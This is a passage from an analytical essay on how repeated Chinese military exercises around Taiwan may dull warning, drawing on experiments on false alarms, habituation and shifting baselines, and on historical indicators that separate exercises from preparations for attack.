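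| Exercise | Date | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | August 2022 | Nearly 450 aircraft entered the zone that month |
| Joint Sword | April 2023 | Another sharp rise in flights |
| Joint Sword-2024A | May 2024 | 46 naval vessels over two days |
| Joint Sword-2024B | October 2024 | 153 aircraft in a day, 111 of them in the zone |
| Strait Thunder-2025A | April 2025 | 135 aircraft and 38 naval vessels over two days |
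| Justice Mission 2025 | 29–30 December 2025 | 207 aircraft over two days |

Justice Mission simulated a blockade of Taiwan's main ports and energy imports, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China & Taiwan Special Report, December 31, 2025* (2025). The drill covered eight zones, some reaching into Taiwan's territorial waters, and disrupted 857 international flights. Chinese forces fired 27 rockets into the sea north of the island but sent no missiles over it and no aircraft carriers near it. In *PLA Justice Mission 2025 Further Rehearses Taiwan Invasion Operations*, Tang (2026) judges that the force was broadly similar in size to those in earlier drills but did more to rehearse the tasks an invasion would require.

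These six exercises took place in six of the 41 months from August 2022 to December 2025, or about 15%. If 90% of attacks began with something that looked like a large exercise, as on the hypothetical border, the likelihood ratio would be about 6. A large exercise around Taiwan is therefore still a useful warning sign.

In what Taiwan's defense ministry calls joint combat readiness patrols, Chinese warships operate with about 15 to 30 aircraft. A patrol of that size would have been a major incident in 2020, but China carried out at least one in every month of 2026 through October, including five in October. These patrols are about as likely whether or not China is preparing to attack, so one more should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

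### The price of a response

An air force can respond to an approaching warplane by scrambling fighters, or launching them at short notice to meet it. Each scramble uses fuel, adds wear to the aircraft and tires the crew, and China has many more aircraft and crews than Taiwan. Taiwan's then defence minister, Yen De-fa, told parliament in October 2020 that scrambling against Chinese aircraft had cost almost $900 million so far that year.

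The following March his deputy, Chang Che-ping, said that the air force no longer sent up fighters every time. It had first begun sending slow aircraft to meet slow Chinese ones, then switched to tracking most flights with ground-based missile units. The ministry, he said, was thinking about a war of attrition. Taiwan would in any case have few grounds to act against most of these flights. It can monitor aircraft that cross the median line but may intercept them only if they enter national airspace, according to TaiwanPlus' *Why Does China Intrude Into Taiwan's Air Defense Identification Zone?*.

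Taiwan therefore responded less visibly, though it did not lower its estimate of the danger. Missile crews still track the flights, at a cost Taiwan can sustain for much longer, but Taiwan loses a pilot's view of the aircraft. During Justice Mission, a Chinese fighter flew just beneath a bomber, a tactic for avoiding radar detection, according to the Taipei Times (2026), summarising a *Financial Times* report. A pilot flying alongside would have seen both aircraft, whereas radar might have shown only one.

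### Preparing for an exercise that becomes an attack

Ships already at sea with crews, fuel and ammunition don't need to load or leave port, steps that analysts would otherwise hope to see. Taiwanese officials similarly argue that constant Chinese operations have blurred the line between peace and war and will leave Taiwan's forces less time to respond (Chung, 2026, *Amid PLA pressure, Taiwan starts drill to simulate rapid deployment*).

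On 24 June 2026, during a five-day "immediate combat readiness" drill, Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, told reporters that "the warning time is shortening" and that the armed forces had to check whether they could respond at once. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says warning time for any China attack is shortening*, the Taiwanese military has begun to base some drills on a scenario in which China suddenly turns a regular exercise into an attack. The June drill focused on the period just before a war, and units practised deploying quickly when ordered.

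Koo did not say how much warning time Taiwan had lost, and as defence minister he has a reason to stress the danger, since his government wants to raise military spending to 5% of GDP by 2030. But Taiwan was sensible to test in peacetime what it could do without any notice, whatever the exact figure. Israel's war plans in 1973 assumed 48 hours' notice, and it had no good plan for getting much less.

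Other drills that summer rehearsed a crisis that develops more slowly. AsiaOne's *Inside Taiwan's nightmare scenario* (2026) describes an exercise in early July in which more than 370 officials in the inland county of Nantou worked through a blockade, an earthquake and then an invasion. In August, during the annual Han Kuang exercises, the navy and coastguard practised breaking a blockade together for the first time, by escorting a merchant ship and clearing mines.

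Beijing blames the tension on Taiwanese separatism and foreign interference. A spokeswoman for its Taiwan Affairs Office said the June drill showed the ruling party's "malicious intent to seek independence by force". *DPP‑staged drills and forum ‘publicity stunts for self-deception’* (Feng, 2026) quotes a Chinese military expert who dismissed the Han Kuang exercises as a political show.

### The unannounced deployment of autumn 2026

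Taiwan detected 2,264 Chinese aircraft in the ten months to October 2026, about half as many as in the same months of 2025. On 15 October the ministry nevertheless said it was watching for large exercises, because the usual season for them was approaching (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan watching for large-scale PLA drills as peak season nears* (2026)).

Late that month and in early November, more than 100 Chinese naval and coastguard vessels, including a group led by the aircraft carrier Liaoning, spread across the western Pacific and the seas around Taiwan. Taiwan detected 49 Chinese military aircraft in 24 hours on 2–3 November, the most in one day so far that year, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán detecta el mayor número de aeronaves de guerra chinas* (2026). China announced no exercise and had already described the carrier's training as an annual routine.

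Jackson Karas, of the Institute for the Study of War, concluded on 6 November that the Chinese navy was probably holding a major exercise that simulated cutting Taiwan off. Freedom Bunker's *China Rehearses Taiwan Blockade In Unannounced Naval War Drill* (2026) reprints parts of his assessment. One group of ships was between Taiwan and the American base on Guam, and another formed a closer ring around Taiwan. Karas noted that ships from three regional commands rarely operate together. He thought Beijing might want the ships' presence to look routine and to show that it could go from peace to war quickly, leaving less time to detect its preparations.

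A senior Taiwanese security official called China's unannounced Pacific drills a "silent exercise" larger than Justice Mission, and compared them to a robber who keeps his gun in his coat pocket so that the bank teller sees the muzzle but nobody sets off the alarm (The Straits Times' *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan*).

Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, disagrees and thinks several operations probably overlapped. The number of ships does not show who is right, since China had also put more than 100 naval and coastguard vessels to sea in early December 2025. Calm weather late in the year suits training for all three fleets, so they could easily be at sea at once. The mix of commands is better evidence for Karas, but only if the ships were working together, which outsiders can hardly tell from their positions. Yang's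 explanation is not much more comforting for warning, because if routine deployments can overlap to produce a fleet of this size, an attacker could assemble one in the same way.

The deployment also exposed a weakness in the daily reports, which did not show the ships gathering further out. The ministry counted an average of only 6.4 Chinese warships a day near Taiwan in October, the lowest monthly figure of the year, partly because a typhoon had kept ships away.

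China named its earlier drills around Taiwan, which gave a kind of informal notice. If large unannounced deployments become common, the lack of an announcement will also stop being a useful warning sign.

### Conditioning, signalling or training

Some observers believe China is deliberately dulling the vigilance of those who monitor it. *Small Wars Journal*, republishing Tang's article, commented that China normalizes such activity to erode the value of warning indicators, and that a few years earlier the exercise would have caused "a real reaction" from the United States. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Pentagon and the US Indo-Pacific Command stayed silent about Justice Mission, while Japan and Australia expressed concern. The silence seems to reflect policy more than habituation, since the Trump administration had been cautious about Taiwan for months and Admiral Sam Paparo,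 the head of the Indo-Pacific Command, had already said that such exercises were rehearsals for an invasion or blockade.

The timing of the large exercises suggests political signalling. Analysts expected a Strait Thunder-2025B in October 2025, but Lai left the wording that most offends Beijing out of his National Day speech, and no exercise followed. In September 2026, 15 aircraft appeared over the five days during and just after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, down from 82 over four days the week before. Connell concludes that China seems to time its flights around diplomacy.

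Others put more weight on training. *Less Politics, More Military*, from the US Air Force's Air University, warns against explaining Chinese flights only as reactions to political events. Tang thinks China is trying to keep its forces ready all year, probably because Xi has told them to be capable of operations against Taiwan by 2027.

Nobody outside China has produced orders or testimony showing that China is deliberately conditioning its neighbours to ignore its military activity. The large exercises fit that aim poorly, because a state that wants its neighbours to stop paying attention does not usually name its drills, publish videos of them and fire rockets near the coast. The patrols fit it better, since they are frequent and China seldom comments on them. But China halved its flights in 2026, which would be an odd choice if it were trying to make them seem normal. Signalling and training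 together explain most of what China has done.

### Invasion, blockade and quarantine

Repeated exercises do less to dull warnings if an attack needs preparations that no exercise can hide. An invasion of Taiwan would require enough ships to carry an army across the strait, and stocks of fuel, ammunition and medical supplies at the ports. Analysts who are relatively relaxed about the daily flights expect to see these ships and supplies gather weeks ahead. China's military sealift is limited, and in July and August 2025 it tried out civilian ships, including six vehicle ferries and six deck cargo ships, in landing exercises (Institute for the Study of War's *China & Taiwan Update, November 25, 2025* (2025)). A mass call-up of such ships would be an obvious warning sign, as the seizure of civilian lorries was in the Soviet Union in 1968.

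China can make a dozen ferries unloading on a beach a weaker warning of invasion by repeating the exercise often. The Maritime Executive's *China's Naval Drills Show Growing Focus on Capturing Taiwan* (2026) describes an analysis, by a satellite intelligence firm and the US Naval War College, of landing drills in autumn 2025 that were much more realistic than earlier ones. China would find it much harder to make the number of ferries needed for an invasion look routine, because taking most of its ferries out of service would disrupt its own trade and travel.

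A blockade needs far less preparation than an invasion. Many of the ships and aircraft would already be in place during an exercise like Justice Mission, and the main visible change would come when they began stopping merchant ships. China would still have to supply the force for weeks and prepare for American intervention, so some warning signs would remain.

A quarantine would need the least preparation. China's coastguard could demand documents from merchant ships and inspect their cargo, and Beijing could present this as ordinary policing of its own territory. Coastguard cutters have kept up a patrol east of Taiwan since June 2026, replacing one another every few weeks. Taiwan's monthly sightings of Chinese coastguard and other official ships rose from at most 46 between January and May to 165 in October. On 31 October China's coastguard announced a "regular law-enforcement patrol" east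 of the island and said it had tightened control of nearby waters. If these patrols began enforcing a quarantine, Taiwan's first unambiguous warning might be a Chinese crew boarding a merchant ship.

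## Experiments on false alarms and on slow change

Taiwan now tracks most Chinese flights with missile crews instead of fighters, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of that change comes from fatigue, sound reasoning or the price of fuel. Experimenters can separate such causes because they control how many alarms are false and how quickly a scene changes. Most of their subjects have been students, householders and nurses, and very few have been people who monitor armies.

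### Habituation and cancelled threats

Even a sea slug habituates, pulling in its gill less and less when it is repeatedly touched without harm. *Habituation Revisited* (Rankin et al., 2009) lists features of habituation that recur across species. The reaction fades faster when the stimulus is frequent and weak, partly returns after a rest, and can return at once if the stimulus clearly changes. A very strong stimulus may cause no habituation. If this holds for military watchers, daily patrols by a few aircraft should reduce their reactions more than a yearly exercise with live rockets.

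People habituate to computer warnings in a similar way. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues scanned volunteers' brains on five consecutive days while showing them the same warnings. The brain's visual response fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people also heeded warnings on their phones less over time, but the decline was smaller for warnings that kept changing their appearance.

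Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, threatened volunteers with painful electric shocks and then cancelled them. He found that every false alarm made the warnings less credible, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. His book *Cry Wolf* (1984) describes a series of these experiments, which began with the threat alone and gradually added protective action, other tasks and differences in personality.

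In one design, three successive warnings came before the shock, and volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz then limited the time for deciding, to see whether he could separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on protective behaviour. The distinction also matters on a border, because a commander may stop feeling afraid but still keep his troops ready.

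The volunteers knew that the laboratory controlled both the warning and the shock, so a cancelled shock was evidence about the laboratory. An intelligence service does not control the attacker it warns about, and it may lose credibility because the attacker changed plans.

### Nurses and hospital alarms

A hospital monitor sounds when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level crosses a set limit. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. About 87% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on the ordinary ward needed no action.

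The researchers counted how many such alarms each patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours. Nurses responded more slowly after 30 to 79 alarms than after fewer than 30, and more slowly still after 80 or more. Workload could explain some of this, since a busy nurse hears more alarms and has less time to answer them.

The same group's larger study, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), did not confirm the result. The number of needless alarms in the previous two hours did not predict how quickly nurses came. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action. The median response took 10.4 minutes, but nurses answered alarms for a lethal heart rhythm in 1.2 minutes. They also came about twice as fast to children who had already needed help after an alarm.

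These nurses rationed their attention fairly sensibly, but two other results are less reassuring. Nurses in their first year responded about twice as fast as more experienced ones, and response times rose from 6.1 minutes in the second hour of a shift to 14.1 minutes in the eighth. The researchers suggested that years of needless alarms might slow nurses more than those of the previous two hours. Experienced nurses may also be slower partly because they have learned which alarms can wait.

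### Tornado warnings and sirens

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used that variation to study casualties from 1986 to 2004. Among tornadoes of similar strength in similar places, they found 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries where the share of past warnings that were false was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas.

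This is the best evidence that false alarms lead to deaths in real emergencies, but it does not show what the victims were thinking. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways the statistics don't account for, such as how hard their storms are to see or how many houses lack a cellar.

Survey results are more confusing. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, questioned 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States in four surveys. People thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio in their county. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether they took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would act.

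Other surveys have also found that residents do not know their county's false alarm ratio, but that the ratio still predicts how they respond. People may learn from each false alarm without keeping count, or some other difference between counties may affect both the ratio and the response. The survey studies and the casualty studies may both be right, since surveys mostly record what people say they do and casualty figures record what happened to them.

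Several other studies found little or no cry-wolf effect. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on their decisions about whether to leave. Nautilus quotes a 2015 review that reached a similar conclusion about most research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods.

In Australia, Brenda Mackie measured fatigue with bushfire warnings among people in fire-prone areas over the 2011–12 season. Fatigue affected their attention and response, but it was highest at the start of the season and then fell. Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth* connects this with winter media reports about the coming season, which had tired people before the official warnings began, so counting only official alarms would have missed the cause.

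The siren in Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people below a dam in Washington state, may be the closest civilian parallel to a repeated military exercise. It sounds every Wednesday at noon as a test, and residents learn as children to ignore it then and to run if they hear it at any other time. On a Tuesday in July 2020, a crew accidentally set off the siren and an announcement that the dam had failed, and cars soon filled the road out of town.

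Seven more false alarms followed over four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody was coming. People had fled at the first unscheduled alarm despite decades of scheduled tests, but a few unscheduled false alarms apparently stopped them from fleeing again. This evidence is anecdotal, though it fits the reasoning behind agreements to announce exercises.

False alarms can also make people better prepared. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency told residents by phone that a ballistic missile was coming, and took 38 minutes to correct the mistake. Some people told researchers that they would never trust the agency again, while others said they would be more ready to take precautions next time. The director of Carnation's centre for older people said that the false alarms there had taught her staff how to evacuate. Israel's Blue-White alert in May 1973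 also had mixed effects.

### What partial compliance costs

People who stop trusting an alarm often respond to it only some of the time. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task interrupted by alarms, some of which were false. About nine in ten roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. For example, they responded to about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were real.

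Matching the share of alarms answered to the share that are real is usually a mistake when all the alarms look alike. Suppose a response costs $1,000, ignoring a real alarm costs $6,000, and 25 alarms in 100 are real. Responding to all of them costs $100,000, and ignoring all of them costs $150,000. Responding to a random 25 costs $25,000 for the responses and, on average, $112,500 for the 18.75 real alarms missed, or $137,500 in all. A government that alerts its forces for one exercise in four because that rate feels about right has the same problem, unless it can tell which exercise deserves the alert.

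In a later series of four laboratory experiments, most participants ignored many alarms when no more than half were valid. They ignored far fewer when they could check whether an alarm was valid, even if checking took effort. The benefit depended on how much other work they had. An analyst watching five borders, for example, has to ignore some signs that an analyst watching one could follow up.

### Giving a probability or an explanation

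If each false alarm damages trust, the people issuing warnings might explain each one afterward or admit the uncertainty in advance. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note from the Warning Research Centre at University College London, recommends both. The evidence is much better for admitting uncertainty than for explaining false alarms.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated in a frost brought a much larger penalty. The researchers varied how often a decision aid recommended salt on nights when no frost came. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, while lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost improved both the decisions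 and people's willingness to follow the advice. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reports a sample of 354 people and describes the cry-wolf effect as moderate.

An earlier version of the task at the University of Washington shows how the probability helped. In the second part, the temperature forecasts became less accurate, and frost was more likely than the forecast temperature suggested. Participants who were not told the chance of frost, some of whom had advice on when to salt, salted on 58% of the nights when they should have, down from 63%. Among those who saw the chance of frost, the figure rose from 64% to 72%. They could see that the risk had gone up, whereas the others probably noticed mainly that the forecasts kept turning out wrong.

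Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate*, tested the same idea in a simpler game. In each of 100 rounds, a student either paid a fixed cost for protection or risked losing 100 tokens. The chance of loss varied between rounds and averaged 50%. When protection cost 75 tokens, it was worth buying only if the chance of loss was at least 75%, so the best choice was usually to take the risk. A government that normally stays off alert faces the same kind of choice. Each version of the game had 30 players, who received either no forecast, the probability of loss, a flat recommendation, or both the probability and the recommendation.

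Recommendations worked better at keeping people to the normal choice, while probabilities worked better at getting them to depart from it when they should. The cry-wolf effect was stronger with recommendations. When the chance of loss is 80%, a recommendation to pay is right every time, but it looks wrong the one time in five that no loss occurs. Giving both the probability and the recommendation kept most of the advantages of each.

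Explaining how the recommendation worked was not a substitute for giving the probability. The Washington researchers got a similar result with 164 students. Some read the arithmetic behind the salting advice, and others read why following it would be better in the long run. Neither group trusted the advice more, or made better decisions overall, than students who received only the advice.

These experiments tested the effect of explaining a rule in advance. Explaining afterwards why a particular alarm proved false may work better, because the explanation can show that the danger was real. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took fewer precautions after a near miss that looked like a successful escape, and more after one that reminded them how badly it could have ended. The Dutch had a series of near misses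 in the winter of 1939–40 and treated them as false alarms. If they had known that Hitler had ordered the attack and then postponed it, each date might have alarmed them more than the last.

Stating a low probability can discourage people from taking a justified precaution, which matters for rare disasters. In the Washington task, salting was worth its cost whenever the chance of frost was above about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, participants who saw the probability salted less often than those who did not. A minister who hears that the chance of war this month is 9% may likewise feel relieved, even though 9% would justify an expensive precaution. Such a warning needs a recommendation as well as a probability.

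Stating the odds in numbers also corrects what people learn from experience about rare events. Hertwig and colleagues found in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) that people who learn the odds by sampling tend to give rare outcomes too little weight, partly because they often have never encountered one. On the hypothetical border with a mobilization in half of all quiet months, each mobilization has a 1.8% chance of preceding an attack, so an officer who has seen 40 has about an even chance of never having seen one followed by an attack.

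Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) ran an online experiment, described in Nautilus, in which people spent points on protection over ten seasons. People spent less when forecasts were prone to false alarms than when forecasts were accurate. They spent more when forecasts were prone to misses, whether or not a warning had come, because they no longer trusted forecasts that no disaster was coming. American intelligence officials reacted similarly over Poland in 1980, after they were criticized over Afghanistan.

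### Changes too gradual to see

A watcher can also miss a danger that grows in steps too small to set off an alarm. Change blindness is the failure to notice a large change in something one is looking at. In *Failure to Detect Changes to People During a Real-World Interaction* (1998), Simons and Levin had an experimenter stop pedestrians to ask for directions. Two men then carried a door between the experimenter and the pedestrian, and a different person took the experimenter's place behind it. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed.

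In *Change Blindness in the Absence of a Visual Disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) showed that people can miss a change even when nothing hides it, if it happens slowly enough. Participants watched short films of a scene in which an object gradually faded away or changed colour. They often missed changes that they would easily have seen if the objects had changed suddenly.

Hollingworth and Henderson (2004), in *Sustained Change Blindness to Incremental Scene Rotation*, rotated a scene one degree at a time across successive pictures. Viewers often accepted a view far from the original as unchanged. But when the experimenters switched straight back to the original view, the same viewers reliably noticed the change. They had been comparing each picture with the previous one, and their memory of the scene had gradually changed with it.

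An analyst who compares this week's activity with last week's will make the same mistake, but one who compares it with a photograph from five years ago has a good chance of avoiding it. In 1973, Egyptian troops repeatedly marched up to the Suez Canal and left a few men behind each time. They were relying on analysts to compare each week only with the one before, whether or not their commanders thought of it that way.

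A healthy frog tries to escape slowly heated water, so the story of the frog that sits still until it boils is a poor illustration of desensitization. A frog did stay in the water in an 1869 experiment, but the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz had removed its brain.

### Baselines that move

Moore and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies May Obscure Public Perception of Climate Change*, studied how quickly people redefine normal weather, using 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the United States from 2014 to 2016. People posted more about the weather when the temperature was unusual for their county and the time of year. When the same unusual temperatures recurred for several years, they posted less. The researchers estimated that people judged what was normal mainly by the weather of the previous two to eight years.

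The posts also showed that unusual temperatures still lowered people's mood as much as before. They had stopped remarking on the heat or cold, but they had not become used to it. Someone who counted only the posts about the weather would have wrongly concluded that it no longer bothered anyone. Counting how often Taiwan sends up fighters would mislead in the same way.

If people who follow the Taiwan Strait adjusted at that speed, the number of flights in 2020, about a tenth of the number in 2025, would already be losing its influence on what they consider normal. Nobody has measured this. Professional watchers also have an advantage over people chatting about the weather, because they keep records.

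Records do not help if nobody consults them, or if each new generation starts its own. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly made this argument in *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995), writing that each generation in his field takes the stocks at the start of its career as the baseline and so measures only the losses since then. His essay presented no data, but others have since tested the idea.

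Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005), in *Rapidly Shifting Environmental Baselines Among Fishers of the Gulf of California*, interviewed 108 Mexican fishers from three generations. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, even though men who had caught them still lived nearby.

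How a trend is shown also affects whether people notice it. Liu, Snell, Griffiths and Dubey (2025), in *Binary Climate Data Visuals Amplify Perceived Impact of Climate Change*, showed some people a graph of a town's winter temperatures and others a record of whether its lake had frozen each year. Both reflected the same warming. In experiments with 799 people, those who saw the yes-or-no record rated the impact of climate change 0.4 standard deviations higher, a small to moderate effect. Follow-up experiments suggested that the yes-or-no record created an illusion of a sudden shift.

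The illusion has a basis in arithmetic. If winter temperatures vary around an average one standard deviation below the point at which the lake freezes, it freezes in about 84% of winters. If the average gradually rises by two standard deviations, it freezes in only 16%. The temperature graph shows a gradual rise amid large yearly variation, while the lake goes from usually freezing to rarely freezing.

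A military analyst could use the same method by recording each day whether any Chinese aircraft crossed the median line, instead of plotting how many flew. The regular crossings that began in August 2022 would have stood out as a break. But by 2024 the answer was yes on most days, and once it is almost always yes, the measure can no longer show an increase. A yes-or-no measure works while activity is passing its threshold. After that, the analyst needs a higher threshold or a different measure.

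### When threats become rare or common

Observers can become more sensitive as well as less. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people whether each of 1,000 dots was blue or purple. When the experimenters gradually cut the share of blue dots from half to 6%, people began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when people were warned that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they could earn money by staying consistent. Similarly, people began to see milder faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and their judgments of whether research proposals were ethical shifted in the same way.

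In one version of the dot experiment, the experimenters made blue dots more common, and people's idea of blue narrowed. This version is closer to the situation of someone watching a neighbour hold more and more exercises, who may stop seeing borderline activity as threatening.

Research on visual search seems to contradict the main result, because rarity made people less inclined to report a threat. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners do. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

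Lyu and colleagues (2021) found a likely reason in *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*. When people learned after each judgement whether they had been right, they were more reluctant to report a target if targets were rare. Without that feedback, rarity made them more willing to report one.

Intelligence work involves both conditions. A forecast of an attack by Friday can be checked on Saturday, and a series of wrong forecasts should make a forecaster more cautious about predicting another attack. A judgement that an exercise shows hostile intent may never be checked, so an analyst can widen his definition of hostile for years without anyone correcting him. This could help explain how the same service can see a threat in every manoeuvre and still be slow to predict an attack. However, the experiments used dots and simple images, and nobody has tested this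 on strategic judgements.

### What carries over to intelligence analysts

Training does not remove these effects. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known results into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancers are rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Like imagery analysts, radiologists look for a rare and serious sign among many ordinary pictures, so this result probably applies to analysts better than any of the weather studies do.

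Analysts can also supply the probabilities that helped people in the weather experiments. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts with what happened. The forecasts were well calibrated, and the analysts were generally less confident than their accuracy justified. But most of the forecasts concerned ordinary political developments, and accuracy on those is little evidence of accuracy on surprise attacks, which are too rare for anyone to build up a forecasting record.

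Working in teams may help less than one would hope. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared people working alone with two-person crews on a simulated flight task with an automated aid. The crews were no better at catching events that the aid failed to report. Analysts who receive the same reports and use the same baseline could all fail in the same way, as the Shin Bet and military intelligence did on the night before 7 October 2023. A team might do better if one member remembers an earlier baseline or has the job of looking it up, but no experiment seems to have tested this.

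The time scale is also very different. Bolton and Katok's students played 100 rounds in about 45 minutes and learned each outcome immediately. An analyst may see two large exercises a year and move to another post after three years. He has too little experience to habituate as the students did, and depends much more on what his predecessors wrote down. Pauly's argument about generations may therefore describe an intelligence office better than the laboratory work on repeated alarms does. Turnover can also reduce habituation, since a newcomer has not sat through the earlier false alarms.

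In almost all of these experiments, a random draw or the weather decided when the danger was real, so a false alarm revealed nothing about the purpose of the next one, and participants' reactions could not change what came next. An army, by contrast, can watch how its neighbour responds to each exercise and time an attack accordingly. Testing whether trained analysts learn to suspect such an opponent would require a human adversary and many repetitions, and none of the studies described here had both.

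## Telling an exercise from preparations for attack

In the alarm experiments, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check whether an alarm was real. A military analyst can check by looking for discriminating indicators, signs that are common before attacks and rare in exercises. On the hypothetical border where mobilizations occur in half of all quiet months, a mobilization alone implies a 1.8% chance of attack. If the analyst also saw blood stocks near the front, the chance could be much higher, unless the neighbour sends blood forward whenever it trains.

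### Preparations that training does not need

An activity is a good sign of preparation for attack, rather than an exercise, if it costs the army a lot, adds little to training and is hard to undo. High cost alone is not enough, because an army may also spend a lot on live-fire exercises to train its troops.

Troops on exercise fire some live ammunition, but they do not need shells for a week of fighting, and few of them get hurt. Large stocks of ammunition are also dangerous to store near a border and laborious to bring back. Regan Copple, a defence researcher, counts the field hospitals near the Ukrainian border in February 2022 as tactical warning in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*. Hospital tents are a weaker sign of attack than blood supplies, because medical units have to practise putting them up and can reuse them.

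Many exercises include a recall of reservists, so a recall alone is weak evidence of preparations for attack. Keeping reservists past their term is stronger evidence, because their employers want them back and each extra week adds less to their training than the one before. Analysts therefore learn more by counting how many go home than by reading the announcement of their release.

An army can usually train with its own lorries. When it has to carry more than it does in peacetime, it takes lorries from farms and factories, and the economy suffers until it returns them. A government can rehearse this on a small scale, as China has done with ferries, but a full rehearsal costs nearly as much as a real mobilization.

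Most exercises have an announced end, so anyone who can see the camps can check whether the troops leave on time. Because staying longer wears out vehicles and men, overstaying shows that something other than training is going on, but not necessarily preparation for an attack. The Soviet units that overstayed in Czechoslovakia in July 1968 were there to put pressure on Prague, and the Russian units that stayed near Ukraine after April 2021 did not attack for another ten months.

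Headquarters on exercise normally need their radios, because they are practising communication among other things. Radio silence can therefore be a warning sign, since it hides the final moves before an attack, but it can also have other causes. A few days after the US Navy issued a war warning on 27 November 1941, Japan changed its radio call signs. The fleet bound for Hawaii then kept silent while stations on shore sent false traffic. Lieutenant Commander Edward Layton, a naval intelligence officer in Hawaii, assumed that the carriers he could not hear were still in home waters, since ships in port used their radios differently from ships at sea.

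Evacuating the families of diplomats or advisers is a sign of real preparations because it disrupts many households, alerts the host country and has no training value. The Soviet evacuation from Cairo and Damascus in October 1973 was a stronger sign still, since Egypt could hardly make Moscow leave its own people in danger to protect the cover story. Destroying diplomatic codes is a similar sign, because a mission that has burned its codes can no longer report home securely. Japanese missions did this before Pearl Harbor. According to Copple, the US Navy knew but did not tell the army's intelligence staff in Hawaii, who therefore judged the danger without one of the best signs available.

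A leader who cuts short a holiday may be about to approve an attack, or he may be dealing with a bad harvest or a rival. Changes to a leader's plans are the weakest of these signs on their own and the easiest to fake. They matter mainly when the armies are already in place and an attack needs only a political decision.

The table shows which signs appeared in four cases. A dash means that the main accounts of the case do not record the sign.

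| Sign | Czechoslovakia 1968 | Egypt and Syria 1973 | Ukraine 2022 | Gaza 2023 | How an attacker could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition and medical supplies sent forward | Supply units mobilized in July | Munitions on the way to the canal on 5 October | Munitions from autumn 2021, then blood and field hospitals | — | Rehearse the whole supply system, at great expense |
| Reservists recalled and kept on | Recalled in July | Recalled in September, with an announced release of only 20,000 | — | — | Announce a release and send a few home |
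| Civilian transport taken | Lorries in July | Syrian vehicles on 26 September | — | — | Rehearse with small numbers |
| Units that do not go home | Troops from the June exercise, for a month | Men hidden at the canal after each march | Units from Zapad-2021, then the force in Belarus | — | Leave a few behind each time |
| Radio silence | 18 August | No, traffic was unusually heavy | — | No, extra phones went live | Practise silence, or send false traffic |
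| Families evacuated | — | Soviet families on 4–5 October | — | — | Leave them where they are |
| Leaders' changed plans | Politburo back in Moscow by 20 August | No, Cairo had invited a foreign minister of defence for 8 October | — | Deif's command centre opened at midnight | Publish a false diary |

No sign appears in all four columns, so the absence of any one sign is little reassurance. Hamas did not need most of them, because its fighters lived a short drive from the fence. The table also leaves out exercises, so it does not show how often these signs appear when no attack follows. Egypt also had bridging equipment at the canal in the spring of 1973, when it did not attack, and nobody seems to have published a count of such cases.

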